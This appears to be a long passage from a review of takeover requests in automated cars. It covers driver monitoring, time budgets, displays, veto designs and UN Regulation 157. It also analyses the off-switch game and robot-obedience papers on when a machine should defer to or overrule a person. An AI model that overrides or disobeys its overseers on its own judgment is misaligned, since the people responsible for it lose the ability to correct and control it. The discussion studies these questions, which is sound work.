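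Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, recorded drivers' eyes during the five seconds before a takeover request, while the drivers watched videos or read news and sent messages. They combined pupil size and the durations of fixations and of the jumps between them into one score. They based the weights on how much these three measures varied and overlapped. They did not test what the drivers knew, so they say the score is not a direct measure of situational awareness.

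The score did help predict how fast drivers would press a "takeover" button. The best model, which also used the driver's age, sex and experience and the type of task and takeover, classified 81.8 per cent of the test cases correctly. The researchers tested it on a fifth of their 108 trials, so it got 18 out of 22 right, and the next-best model got 16. With so few cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 93 per cent. Each of the 27 drivers contributed four trials, and the researchers split the trials at random. The model had therefore probably learned from other trials by many of the drivers it was tested on, whereas a model in a car would have to make predictions for new drivers.

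### Missed drivers and false alarms

Even perfect eye tracking records only where a person looked, not whether they understood what they saw or can predict what will happen next. A camera can therefore rule out readiness more reliably than confirm it. A driver whose eyes are closed, or who has not looked in the mirror at all, is not ready to change lanes.

Any monitor will also make mistakes, and how much they matter depends on how many drivers are unready. Suppose 50 in every 1,000 drivers are not ready when the car is about to hand over, and a monitor correctly identifies 90 per cent of the unready drivers and 90 per cent of the ready ones.

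| | Monitor raises an alarm | Monitor raises no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 drivers who are not ready | 45 | 5 |
| 950 drivers who are ready | 95 | 855 |

Of the 1,000 drivers, 50 are not ready. The monitor misses five of them, who still receive control, and about two-thirds of its alarms (95 of 140) are false. It classifies 900 drivers correctly. A monitor that classified every driver as ready would be correct for 950 but would miss all 50 who were not, so a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of safety.

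A more sensitive monitor misses fewer unready drivers but raises more false alarms. Whether the added sensitivity is worthwhile depends on how the car responds to an alarm. If the car only chimes again and slows slightly, 95 false alarms are a nuisance, but if it brakes hard on a motorway, they could cause crashes. Uber faced the same trade-off when it made its test cars wait a second before braking.

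### A time budget for each driver

Liang and colleagues propose that the car should set the time budget separately for each takeover:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer.

The buffer leaves time for the manoeuvre and must also cover errors in the predicted takeover time. It should probably be longer when the predicted time is longer, because conditions that slow the first response, such as dense traffic, also tend to make the rest of the takeover harder.

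Suppose that on the motorway the car predicts that a driver watching the road will need two seconds, and adds a buffer of five, for a total of seven seconds, or 210 metres at 30 metres per second. For a driver typing on a tablet, it predicts four seconds and adds eight, for a total of 12 seconds, or 360 metres. The car detects the roadworks 240 metres away, which is enough for the first driver but not the second. It could get the missing 120 metres from a map that already showed the roadworks, or it could start braking gently when it asks the driver to take over. If it slows at about 1.7 metres per second squared, it takes 12 seconds to cover the 240 metres and reaches the roadworks at 36 km/h.

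Liang and colleagues hypothesize that outcomes follow an upside-down U, getting worse when the budget is too short or too long, but more gradually when it is too long. They expect an overlong budget to reduce mostly comfort, efficiency and trust, with safety staying high unless the driver mistakes an early request for a false alarm. They call for simulator experiments to measure the curve. If they are right about its shape, a designer who is unsure should choose a budget that is too long over one that is too short.

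*From prediction to prevention* (2026) used data from 44 drivers on simulated motorway-style ramps to predict takeover time from mental workload, driving style and the risk at that moment. But takeover time is a poor guide to how much help a driver needs. A system that learned only from takeover times would predict a fast response from people like the phone users in the Department for Transport's study, who began to drive with the film or game still going. It might then give them less time than it gives someone who puts everything away first. Drivers who are quick to touch the wheel but slow to look around would need a longer buffer, and nobody seems to have tested a rule that gives them one.

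### Warning earlier, and saying why

Giving everyone more time is simpler than predicting who needs it. In an experiment listed by Liang and colleagues, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave drivers 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds to take over at 60 km/h. Average takeover time rose from 2.1 seconds with the shortest budget to 3.1 with the longest. Drivers therefore had about 12 seconds left after their first input with the longest budget, compared with about one second with the shortest. Wu and colleagues recommended the 15-second budget.

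However, people may not always use extra time to look around. In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) gave 37 people a countdown of 4, 8 or 12 seconds before a simulated car stopped driving itself. There was no hazard ahead, and some participants let the whole countdown run out before taking over. They may have been watching the road as they waited, but a longer countdown could also encourage people to finish their other task first.

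An early request can also puzzle a driver who cannot yet see the reason for it, as it did some of the Stanford participants who had eight seconds. The obvious remedy is for the car to explain why. In *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019) tested spoken messages about stopped vehicles on a simulated 70 mph highway. Each of their 30 participants drove once with no message, once with a short status update and once with the update followed by advice on what to do. During the drives, they searched a touchscreen for a Q among many Os, earning a point for each Q they found and losing 15 if they came within 76 metres of a stopped vehicle before changing lanes.

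The messages increased the drivers' trust in the car and improved their performance on the letter task, which was the purpose of the experiment. It treated less checking of the road as a sign of trust, so it does not show that giving a reason makes takeovers safer. There was no other moving traffic, so drivers who changed lanes as advised without checking the mirror took no risk. On a busy motorway, "roadworks ahead, left lane closed" would save the driver from working out why the car had chimed, but "change lanes now" could make checking the next lane seem unnecessary.

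### When more information makes things worse

A display can also show the driver where the other cars are. That seems useful, since drivers need several seconds to find this out for themselves. But in the study by Chengmin Zhou and colleagues, whose gaze results came up earlier, the display that drew all the surrounding traffic did worst. Each of the three designs appeared on the windscreen:

- a simple drawing of the lane lines and the driver's own car;
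- a moving picture of several lanes and the traffic in them;
- augmented reality, which marked the lanes and other road users directly on the view of the real road.

Participants watched videos and clicked a mouse or pressed the space bar when they thought they should take over. They then answered six SAGAT questions. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| Display | Simple scene | Medium scene | Complex scene |
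|---|---|---|---|
| Simple drawing | 67 | 71 | 64 |
| Picture of surrounding traffic | 57 | 59 | 24 |
| Augmented reality | 93 | 80 | 84 |

The picture of the surrounding traffic contained more information than the simple drawing, yet people who used it knew less. They probably had to match each car in the picture with a real one, which takes time and requires looking back and forth. Augmented reality removes that step because it puts the mark on the real car.

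In the medium scenes, people with the traffic picture took an average of 1.7 seconds to respond, compared with 0.8 seconds for those with augmented reality. The evidence for a general delay is weak, because the paper's abstract reports a *p*-value of 0.09, above the study's threshold of 0.05. In the complex scenes, people with the traffic picture responded in about 0.7 seconds, as fast as those with the simple drawing, but they answered less than a quarter of the questions correctly. A designer who measured only reaction time in those scenes would have missed this problem with the display.

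Only six people saw each combination of display and scene, and all were young, so the exact percentages could easily change in a larger study. But the gap in the complex scenes is large enough to take seriously. A car maker could avoid the problem by showing only what the driver needs for the next decision, such as a mark on the one car that is gaining on the driver. This works only if the system marks the right car, because a driver who sees one marked car may assume there are no others.

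Where a warning appears may matter too. Gomaa and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 29 people saw the takeover request either on the windscreen or on a tablet beside the wheel. Based on both experiments, they suggest windscreen warnings and more time for harmless takeovers in complex surroundings, and warnings lower down with less time for hazards in simple surroundings. The advice to give less time for hazards needs more support, because they varied the time only in the experiment without hazards and always gave seven seconds in the other.

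### Passing control over gradually

In a gradual transfer, the car and the driver steer together for a few seconds, and the car's share shrinks:

steering = *w* × car's command + (1 − *w*) × driver's command.

If *w* falls steadily from 1 to 0 over four seconds, the driver and the automation each have half the control after two seconds. If a startled driver turns the wheel 20 degrees at that moment, while the automation is steering straight, the car responds as if to a 10-degree turn. This could reduce the effect of drivers' first corrections when they are too large.

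The same rule halves a correct swerve around something the car has failed to detect. Gradual transfer therefore suits a planned takeover, such as at the end of a motorway, where the automation still works and the driver only has to get used to steering again. It is poorly suited to a sensor failure, because the car's share of the steering may be wrong. Drivers would also need to feel or see how much control they had, or they might turn the wheel further to compensate and then find that the car was no longer sharing the steering.

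There is little evidence on whether transferring control gradually helps, because most of the studies that Wintersberger and colleagues surveyed switched control in a single step. A fair experiment would have to include some takeovers in which the automation was wrong, because testing only reliable automation would bias the results towards sharing control.

### Slowing down to buy time

If the driver still isn't ready, the car can begin its minimal risk manoeuvre. At the roadworks, a car that brakes at a gentle 2 metres per second squared from the moment of the request stops after 15 seconds, 15 metres before the cones. Braking also gives more time to a driver who takes over before the car stops. After five seconds, the slowing car is 115 metres from the cones and travelling at 20 metres per second, so at that speed it would reach them in nearly six more seconds, compared with three for a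 car that hadn't slowed.

Araluce and colleagues built a rule of this kind into their simulator. The car signaled the driver to take over when it was five seconds from hitting the vehicle ahead. It handed over control 4.5 seconds later if the driver's gaze had returned to the scene. Otherwise, it made an emergency stop and kept control until the driver was looking. They did not compare this rule with an ordinary handover, so the experiment doesn't show how many crashes the rule would prevent.

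The rule is also easy to satisfy. On average, drivers looked at the screens 0.86 seconds after the request but did not look at the vehicle ahead until 1.96 seconds. A car that released control as soon as the driver looked up would do so, on average, about a second before the driver looked at the vehicle they were about to hit. It would be safer to require the driver to look at each object that matters for the next manoeuvre, including the mirror if they are likely to change lanes. The car could keep slowing until the driver has done so.

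Slowing down gives the driver more time to understand the roadworks, but the driver may need to join faster traffic in the open lane, which then requires a much larger gap. If the driver is still doing 30 metres per second, a car 100 metres behind in the open lane and travelling at 36 metres per second would take about 17 seconds to draw level. After eight seconds of gentle braking, the driver is doing 14 metres per second, and a car at the same distance and speed would draw level in less than five seconds. Traffic behind in the closed lane also has to slow down or stop, and some of those drivers may be looking at their own phones.

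## When should the machine act on the person's decision?

Even when a car slows down to give its driver more time, the driver may give a command before understanding what is happening on the road. Suppose the driver turns the wheel two seconds after the takeover request. The car can follow the command, delay it for a few seconds while the driver looks around, or ignore it and use its own fallback, such as braking in its lane. The designer has to choose the rule in advance, and the right choice depends on how likely the driver and the fallback are to be right, how much harm each would do if wrong, and how much harm waiting could do.

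### Obey, wait or overrule

The figures in this example are invented. A wrong lane change does 100 units of harm because it puts the car in front of faster traffic. Braking in the lane is the wrong choice 15 per cent of the time. It then does 40 units of harm because someone may run into the back of the car, so its expected harm is 0.15 × 40 = 6 units. The driver's chance of being right rises from 70 per cent after two seconds to 97 per cent after eight seconds and 98 per cent after 14 seconds.

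The table gives the expected harm of each option at three moments on one journey.

| Moment | Follow the lane change now | Wait six seconds, then follow | Brake in the lane now | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s after a request, with roadworks far ahead | 30 | 3, plus 2 for waiting | 6 | Wait |
| 8 s after the same request | 3 | 2, plus 5 for waiting | 6 | Obey |
| 2 s after a later request, with a stopped lorry close ahead | 30 | 3, plus 80 for waiting | 6 | Overrule |

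The driver is equally likely to be right in the first and last rows. The car should wait in one case and overrule the driver in the other only because waiting is so much more harmful there.

When there is no time to wait, the car should follow the command if

(1 − *p*) × harm of the person's error < (1 − *q*) × harm of the fallback's error,

where *p* is the chance that the person is right and *q* is the chance that the fallback is right. With these figures, *p* has to exceed 94 per cent. If the fallback were right only half the time, its expected harm would be 20, and a driver who was right 80 per cent of the time would be good enough.

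The threshold also depends on the command. If braking unnecessarily does only 10 units of harm, a driver who is right 70 per cent of the time causes an expected harm of 3 by braking, which is less than the fallback's 6. The car should then obey the brake pedal at once but hold back a lane change by the same driver. A remote assistant's "go" also needs more checking than a "stay". A second look at the school bus in Austin would have done little harm because the car had already stopped.

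Waiting is worthwhile only if the person's decisions improve with time. In the Delft clips with a stationary car, extra viewing time hardly improved people's choices, so waiting for the driver in that situation would mostly reduce the distance left to respond.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, studied how the time available affects a driver's decision. In two simulator studies with 54 people each, drivers chose whether to follow a car's suggestions about routes, overtaking and avoiding collisions. The researchers scored each choice using gains and losses rated by 315 survey respondents, weighted by how often the car's suggestions were right. With more than 3.5 seconds, drivers came close to the best possible score. With less, they tended to make the same cautious choice whatever the car suggested. The 3.5 seconds covers only weighing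 the suggestion, and checking it against the traffic would probably take longer. A choice that a person would have made in any situation also gives the car no information about the current one, which matters in the theory of when a machine should defer.

### The value of asking

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that a person can switch off. The robot is designed to do what is best for the person but is unsure how good its plan is. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to allow or stop it. A driverless car that proposes a route past roadworks to a remote assistant is in much the same position.

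Suppose the robot's estimate of the plan's value follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, where zero is the value of switching off. The value of deferring, compared with the robot's best choice on its own, is

Δ = σ² × *s* − |μ| × *c*.

Here *s* measures how strongly the person's answer depends on the plan's true value, as the average rise in the chance of a "yes" for each small improvement in the plan. The chance that the person overturns what the robot would have done is *c*. If the person's answers have nothing to do with the plan, *s* is zero and asking can only do harm.

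Take a plan with an average value of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, so there is a 31 per cent chance that it does more harm than good. For a person who always answers correctly, *s* is 0.176 and *c* is 0.309, so deferring is worth 4 × 0.176 − 0.309, or about 0.40. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a less reliable person with a number β. The chance that this person allows a plan of value *U* is 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β)), so the answers become more random as β rises. Putting numbers into the formula gives these results:

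| β | Share of wrong answers | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.21 |
| 2 | 31% | 0 |
| 4 | 39% | −0.21 |

The break-even point is β = σ² / (2|μ|), which is 2 here, where the person is wrong as often as the robot would be if it never asked. In this model, a robot should defer to anyone who makes fewer mistakes than it would make alone.

That simple rule depends on the model's assumption that people rarely make mistakes when a lot is at stake. A hurried driver doesn't fit this assumption well, because someone who has not looked in the mirror will pull out whether the next car is far behind or right alongside. If the person's mistakes were equally likely at any stakes, the break-even point in this example would fall from 31 per cent wrong answers to 22 per cent. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg and colleagues,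 2017) works out the robot's best choice for any pattern of beliefs and errors, and calls the original assumptions typically unrealistic.

The game also assumes that waiting has no downside and that the robot's uncertainty is mainly about what the person wants. During a takeover, waiting leaves less road in which to react, and the car and driver share the goal of avoiding a crash. The uncertainty is about where the other cars are, and the driver may have less information about that than the car's sensors provide.

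Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised that some people should not get the final say. In their example, a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. A driver who has just looked up from a film is a capable adult, but for a few seconds may be no better able than the toddler to judge a lane change.

A designer could make the robot defer more by programming it to be more uncertain, but it would then also defer to people who have less information than it does, and its plans would become less useful. The paper finds that performance is best when the robot's uncertainty matches the true uncertainty.

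### Obeying with an incomplete model

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) considered a robot that receives a series of orders and learns from them what the person wants. They proved that if the person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot with a correct model does better by acting on what it has learned than by always obeying. It gains nothing by disobeying a person who never gives bad orders. They argue that a car should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in snow, but should not let a child turn on manual driving by accident.

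The result changes if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations with ten relevant features, a robot whose model lacked some of them disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. If nothing in the robot's model could make an order the best choice, the robot would never follow it.

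These features describe what a person values, but the same problem arises with facts. Suppose a driver steers onto the hard shoulder because a lorry behind is not slowing down. If the car's software tracks only what is ahead, it will treat this sensible command as a mistake.

Milli and colleagues suggest a safeguard for this. The robot obeys its first orders regardless and records how often it would have obeyed an order if that order had been its first. If the robot uses a common estimation method and has a good model, it should nearly always have obeyed. If it often would have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. Their simulated robot used ten orders. A driver who gets a takeover request every few months would take years to provide ten, and might be alert for some and half asleep for others. A manufacturer could pool many drivers' takeovers, which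 would help it find features missing from the model but would not show whether a particular driver had looked in the mirror. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience while their models remain unreliable.

### When each side knows something different

In the usual takeover, the person and the machine each have information that the other lacks, and neither of these models covers that case. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) adds it to the off-switch game. In the paper's main example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and the table gives the value of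 running it.

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user's best policy is to say yes only when their computer has the new version, and the average result is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, which could crash an old computer, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So it can be best for a machine not to ask, even if the person always reasons well.

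Garber and colleagues also proved that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can make every decision without loss. A machine that can pass on everything it has observed can therefore always leave the decision to the person. Between these extremes, the effects of information are harder to predict. In one version of the example, letting the user see the full version number raises the average result from 1 to 1.33, but under the best policy the assistant then asks less often. A better display could likewise mean that a car should ask its driver fewer questions.

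Garber and colleagues' main results assume one round, no penalty for asking, and a perfectly rational person who knows the machine's policy. In the first example, the user can tell from being asked that the code must be for the new version. A driver who hears the same chime for roadworks and for a failed sensor can't tell which one caused it, and a hurried driver might not work it out even with two different chimes. When the researchers modelled a person who ignores what the question implies, they found cases in which giving that person more information made the result worse.

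For a takeover, the theory suggests dividing the decision between the driver and the car according to the information each has. The driver can judge whether a workman is waving the car into the next lane, and the car can measure whether there is a gap in that lane. If the driver would need several seconds to absorb the measurement, the car could let the driver choose the lane and delay the move until the gap is safe.

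### Measuring trust in a person

A machine that treats people differently according to their abilities needs an estimate of those abilities. Researchers call this artificial trust. Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Bi-directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration*, define it as the probability that a person will succeed at a task. Each skill and each task requirement has a value between 0 and 1. If the robot has narrowed a person's skill down to somewhere between *l* and *u*, its trust for a task that needs a skill of *r* within that range is

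trust = (*u* − *r*) / (*u* − *l*).

Suppose a driver's skill at judging gaps is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9, and a lane change needs 0.6. Trust is then 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. If the task also needs a second skill for which trust is 0.5, the robot multiplies the two and gets 0.3.

The robot updates the range after watching the person. In the simplest version, if the driver succeeds at a task that needs 0.7, *l* rises to 0.7 and trust for the easier lane change jumps to 1, so a single lucky success could lead to complete trust. The paper also offers a slower method that would avoid this by using how often the person has succeeded at many tasks.

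The main problem in a takeover is that the same driver is much less able to judge a gap after two seconds than after 20, and neither method captures this. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues tested the robot's trust in a person only in simulation, with abilities that never changed. Their experiment with 284 people measured people's trust in an automated car instead. A car could combine a driver's long-term record with a live estimate of readiness, but that estimate would have all the weaknesses of monitoring gaze.

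The wider field has the same gap between models and practice. *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers on robots that estimate how much a person trusts them or how much they should trust a person. Of these, 55 tested their models only in simulation, and most of the tests with real robots took place in laboratories.

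A machine can also assess a person by the robot's performance. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) tested a simulated rescue robot with 20 operators. For half of them, the software could switch between remote driving and autonomous navigation by itself. It decided when to switch by measuring how far the robot's speed towards its goal fell below the speed an ideal planner would achieve. This rule doesn't require a model of what the operator knows, but an operator who stops to look for a victim under rubble would produce the same shortfall as one who has lost track of the robot.

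### Aircraft that limit their pilots

Some aircraft already override pilots' commands without estimating how much the pilot understands. Airbus introduced flight-envelope protection on the A320 airliner in 1988. In normal operation, the flight computers keep the aircraft within set limits of bank, pitch and angle of attack, however far the pilot moves the sidestick. On Boeing's 777, the controls get heavier near the limits, but the pilot can exceed them by applying more force.

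In January 2009, an A320 lost thrust in both engines after hitting birds, and the captain landed it on the Hudson River. Everyone survived. The NTSB found that the plane's stall protection let him pull the stick fully back without stalling, but also damped his nose-up commands just before touchdown.

The protection depends on accurate data. In October 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas A330 sent false readings of the angle between the wings and the air. The flight computers twice pushed the nose down, injuring more than 100 people. Airbus designed the protection to turn off if the computers detect unreliable data, which is why the crew of Air France 447 had to fly without it.

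Airliners with the protection lose control less often than older types, but they are also newer and differ in many other ways, so it is hard to tell how many accidents the protection has prevented.

Automatic ground-collision avoidance has a clearer record. The US Air Force began using it on F-16 fighters in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot hasn't pulled up by nearly the last moment when recovery is possible, the system rolls the wings level, climbs steeply and then hands back control. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a hard turn. By 2019 its developers had credited it with saving at least seven aircraft. That count doesn't show how often the system intervened needlessly, but the designers ranked avoiding harm and not getting in the pilot's way above preventing collisions, and pilots can override the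 system.

By the earlier calculation, this is an easy case. Almost no pilot means to fly into a hillside, so continuing is nearly always wrong, and the map and the aircraft's position are enough to detect the hill. The answer is the same whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or confused. A lane change is harder because other drivers move, and because the lane the car rates as more dangerous may be the only way to avoid a crash.

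### The case against a veto

A takeover request usually means that the machine has reached its limits, so it is a bad time to let the machine overrule the person. Suppose a car assesses 10,000 situations and gets 100 wrong, including 60 of the 200 in which it requests a takeover. It is right 99 per cent of the time overall, but only 70 per cent of the time when it requests a takeover, which is when it might overrule the driver. A designer who used the overall figure for *q* would make the car overrule people too often.

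A veto may also change how people behave. In Merat and Jamson's study, many drivers braked only after an alarm. Drivers who know that the car will block a dangerous lane change may similarly stop checking the mirror, which would put them in more danger whenever the veto failed.

Another objection is that a veto separates authority from responsibility. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when a system they had little control over fails, and her examples include Air France 447. Blaming the nearest person protects the technology and its makers, unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside. If a car blocked a driver's swerve and then hit something, the driver might be formally responsible for a crash that the car had stopped them from avoiding.

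Some people therefore ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons for acting, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it. A car that blocks a driver's sensible swerve fails the first condition, but handing control to a driver who looked up two seconds ago fails the second, because that driver doesn't yet understand what the car is doing. Meaningful human control therefore doesn't require the machine to obey every command at once.

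### What a narrow veto could do

The objection that the machine can't handle the situation is weaker when the veto depends on something the machine can still measure well. A car that can't interpret a workman's wave may still measure the distance to the next vehicle accurately. That would justify delaying a lane change into an occupied space, but not overruling the driver about the wave. If the car requested the takeover because its side sensors had failed, the veto should be off, and the driver needs to know that.

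The car can also let a driver who insists override its veto. It might resist the first turn of the wheel and follow a firmer second one, much as a Boeing airliner lets the pilot override its limits by applying more force. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, has clauses on overriding. One drawback is that a startled driver may also turn the wheel hard, so force alone is a poor sign of a considered decision. The extra push would also delay the car's response when the driver is right.

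Answering the objection about blame requires a rule on responsibility as well as a technical fix. The maker could be held responsible for whatever happens while the car is holding back a command, and the car could record what the driver did, what it blocked and what its sensors showed. Investigators could then check whether the lane really was occupied. Leaving out the veto is also a design decision, because it gives full control to a person who has had two seconds to take in the road. In Tempe, the driver was criminally charged, and the company that designed the system was not.

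The case for a veto is therefore strongest when a command is clearly about to cause a collision, the relevant sensor is working and the fallback is safe. It is weak for commands to brake or stay put, which usually do little harm when wrong. An experimenter could test whether a narrow veto helps by giving it to half the drivers in a simulator and including some takeovers in which the car's sensors are wrong. The experimenter would have to count the good swerves the car blocked as well as the collisions it prevented, and check whether drivers with the veto looked in the mirror less.

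## How do safety rules allow for the delay?

Some safety rules give the person a set number of seconds or minutes. Others set no time but require the machine, or the colleague going off duty, to keep working until the person is ready. The table compares the main ones.

| Setting | Time the person gets | What happens in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 cars, UN Regulation 157 | At least 10 seconds before the fallback starts, except after a severe failure | The car keeps driving, then stops |
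| Level 3 cars, UK Automated Vehicles Act | Long enough to prepare and take control, with no number in the Act | The car keeps driving, and the person is not answerable for how it drives |
| Remote supervision in Germany | A "sufficient" reserve, with no number | The vehicle brings itself to a safe state if necessary |
| Nuclear plants in many countries | Often 30 minutes | Automatic systems control the accident |
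| Relief of an air traffic controller | As long as the incoming controller needs | The outgoing controller keeps working |
| High-risk AI in the EU | No set time | Depends on the design |

### Ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

The main international rule for Level 3 cars, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), covers automated lane keeping systems. These drive only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original rule limited them to 60 km/h. The version with amendments that took effect in January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. The Council of the European Union listed the regulation among those up for amendment in June 2026, so some details may have changed.

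If the driver doesn't respond to a transition demand, the car must start a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began. This clause restricts the car, and the driver can still take over during the manoeuvre, although the Department for Transport describes it as a requirement to take over within 10 seconds. Most people can make a first control input in that time, but many need longer, up to about 20 seconds, to know enough about their surroundings.

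For an event known in advance, such as reaching the car's motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. It needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 metres per second squared, normally the hardest braking the manoeuvre should use. The demand therefore has to come at least 524 metres before the exit, a distance the car would cover in about 19 seconds, including the braking.

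Roadworks count as an unplanned event, so the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects them. In the motorway example, the car would have reached the cones, 240 metres ahead, two seconds before the minimal risk manoeuvre could start. The regulation addresses this by requiring the car to keep driving throughout the demand and to be able to stop for a blocked lane. A car that complied would have to brake for the cones while the demand was still active. Stopping in that distance from 30 metres per second takes a steady deceleration of 1.9 metres per second squared. The driver would have to deal with a slowing car and faster traffic behind, but the automation could not just stop controlling the car at the cones.

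The takeover demand must combine a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and it must escalate within four seconds. The car also has to switch off any film or game on its own screens, but it cannot do this on a phone the driver is holding.

After a severe failure, such as a loss of power, the car may immediately start the minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop in the safest place it can reach. A car may use the system above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the manoeuvre, because stopping in a fast lane could cause a crash.

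### Awake, then attentive

While the car drives itself, it must check that the driver is *available*, meaning in position and able to respond to a demand. It needs at least two signs of this from the last 30 seconds, such as a blink and a deliberate head movement. If it doesn't find them, it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand.

If a driver falls asleep just after giving the second sign, the car may take 30 seconds to notice, 15 more to issue the demand and another 10 to start the minimal risk manoeuvre. At 130 km/h, it travels almost two kilometres in those 55 seconds. This delay is acceptable only because the car is still driving and must handle whatever happens in that time.

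Being *attentive* is a separate test, which the driver passes by looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or keeping the head turned mainly towards the driving task. During a transition demand, the system may switch off once the driver takes hold of the wheel and passes this test, so a driver who looks straight ahead can receive control without checking a mirror. The rule that Araluce and colleagues built into their simulator had the same weakness. The manufacturer decides how to confirm where the driver is looking, and the approval authority's testers assess the evidence.

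The test also affects the steering. A driver can override the system by turning the wheel, but only with enough force and for long enough. The regulation requires this threshold to vary with the driver's attentiveness, but gives no figures. It also doesn't specify whether the threshold should be higher or lower for an inattentive driver, though presumably a driver who is looking away has to push harder or for longer. Two cars that comply could therefore respond quite differently to the same startled grab of the wheel.

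### When the car may resist the driver

The introduction to the regulation says that the driver can always override the system, but a later clause allows the car to reduce or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input is creating an imminent risk of collision. The regulation defines a risk as imminent if braking at less than 5 metres per second squared cannot avoid the collision. This exception is close to the narrow veto described in the previous section, but manufacturers can leave it out.

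The definition works well for a driver who steers towards a barrier or into a lorry alongside. It is less clear for the driver at the roadworks who pulls out ten metres in front of a faster car, because braking does not prevent a collision from behind. The regulation sets a much clearer standard for lane changes that the car makes by itself. The car behind must not have to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared, starting 0.4 seconds after the manoeuvre begins, and must never come closer than the distance the automated car covers in one second. If the car behind is gaining 6 metres per second on a car travelling at 30, the required gap is

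6 × 0.4 + 6² / (2 × 3) + 30 = 38.4 metres.

The automation would need almost four times the gap that the driver used. A regulator could require the car to compare a driver's first lane change with this standard and at least warn the driver, but the current text doesn't require this.

It lets the driver override the system more easily by braking than by steering. If the driver brakes harder than the system, the car normally has to follow the driver's input. This fits the earlier argument that a car should respond more readily to the brake pedal than to the steering wheel.

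The regulation also covers the first moments after the system switches off. Automatic emergency braking must stay on, so a driver who assumes it is still on will be right. The car may keep helping with the steering and gradually reduce that help.

### The newer UN regulation

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum voted for a much broader set of rules on automated driving systems, covering both cars that need a person to take over and cars that don't. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the forum put the same requirements into two agreements. Countries recognise one another's approvals under the 1958 agreement, but not under the 1998 agreement, through which the United States, China and Canada took part.

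The version under the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation 185, was not yet in force in early October 2026. UN News (2026) reported in June that it would take effect in about a month, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them object. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expects it to take effect in January 2027.

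The version under the 1998 agreement, Global Technical Regulation 26, takes effect only through national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start the process of adopting some or all of it, and that a country that decides it can't must explain why in writing. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China's industry ministry is preparing mandatory standards for Level 3 and Level 4 that go further, with more detailed technical requirements and stronger rules on training users.

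Regulation 157 consists largely of pass-or-fail numerical requirements. The new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the system is safe (a *safety case*) and monitoring after sale, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This could suit takeovers well, because a manufacturer could show that its drivers need 15 seconds in heavy traffic and design for that, whereas a fixed number might encourage it to stop at ten. But the result would depend heavily on the quality of the evidence, and an assessor who accepts takeover time as proof of readiness would approve cars whose drivers take control without checking the traffic around them.

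GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises regulatory documents, describes a proposal from Canada, the Netherlands, the UK and a road safety group to explain what "the driving task relevant area" means. The area would include the windscreen, side windows, instruments and all three mirrors. A suitable driver might need to have looked at one or several of these zones, depending on the car and the situation. An assessor could then ask for a mirror check before a likely lane change, which the attentiveness test in Regulation 157 doesn't require. However, the explanation belongs in a guidance document, which can't create new obligations.

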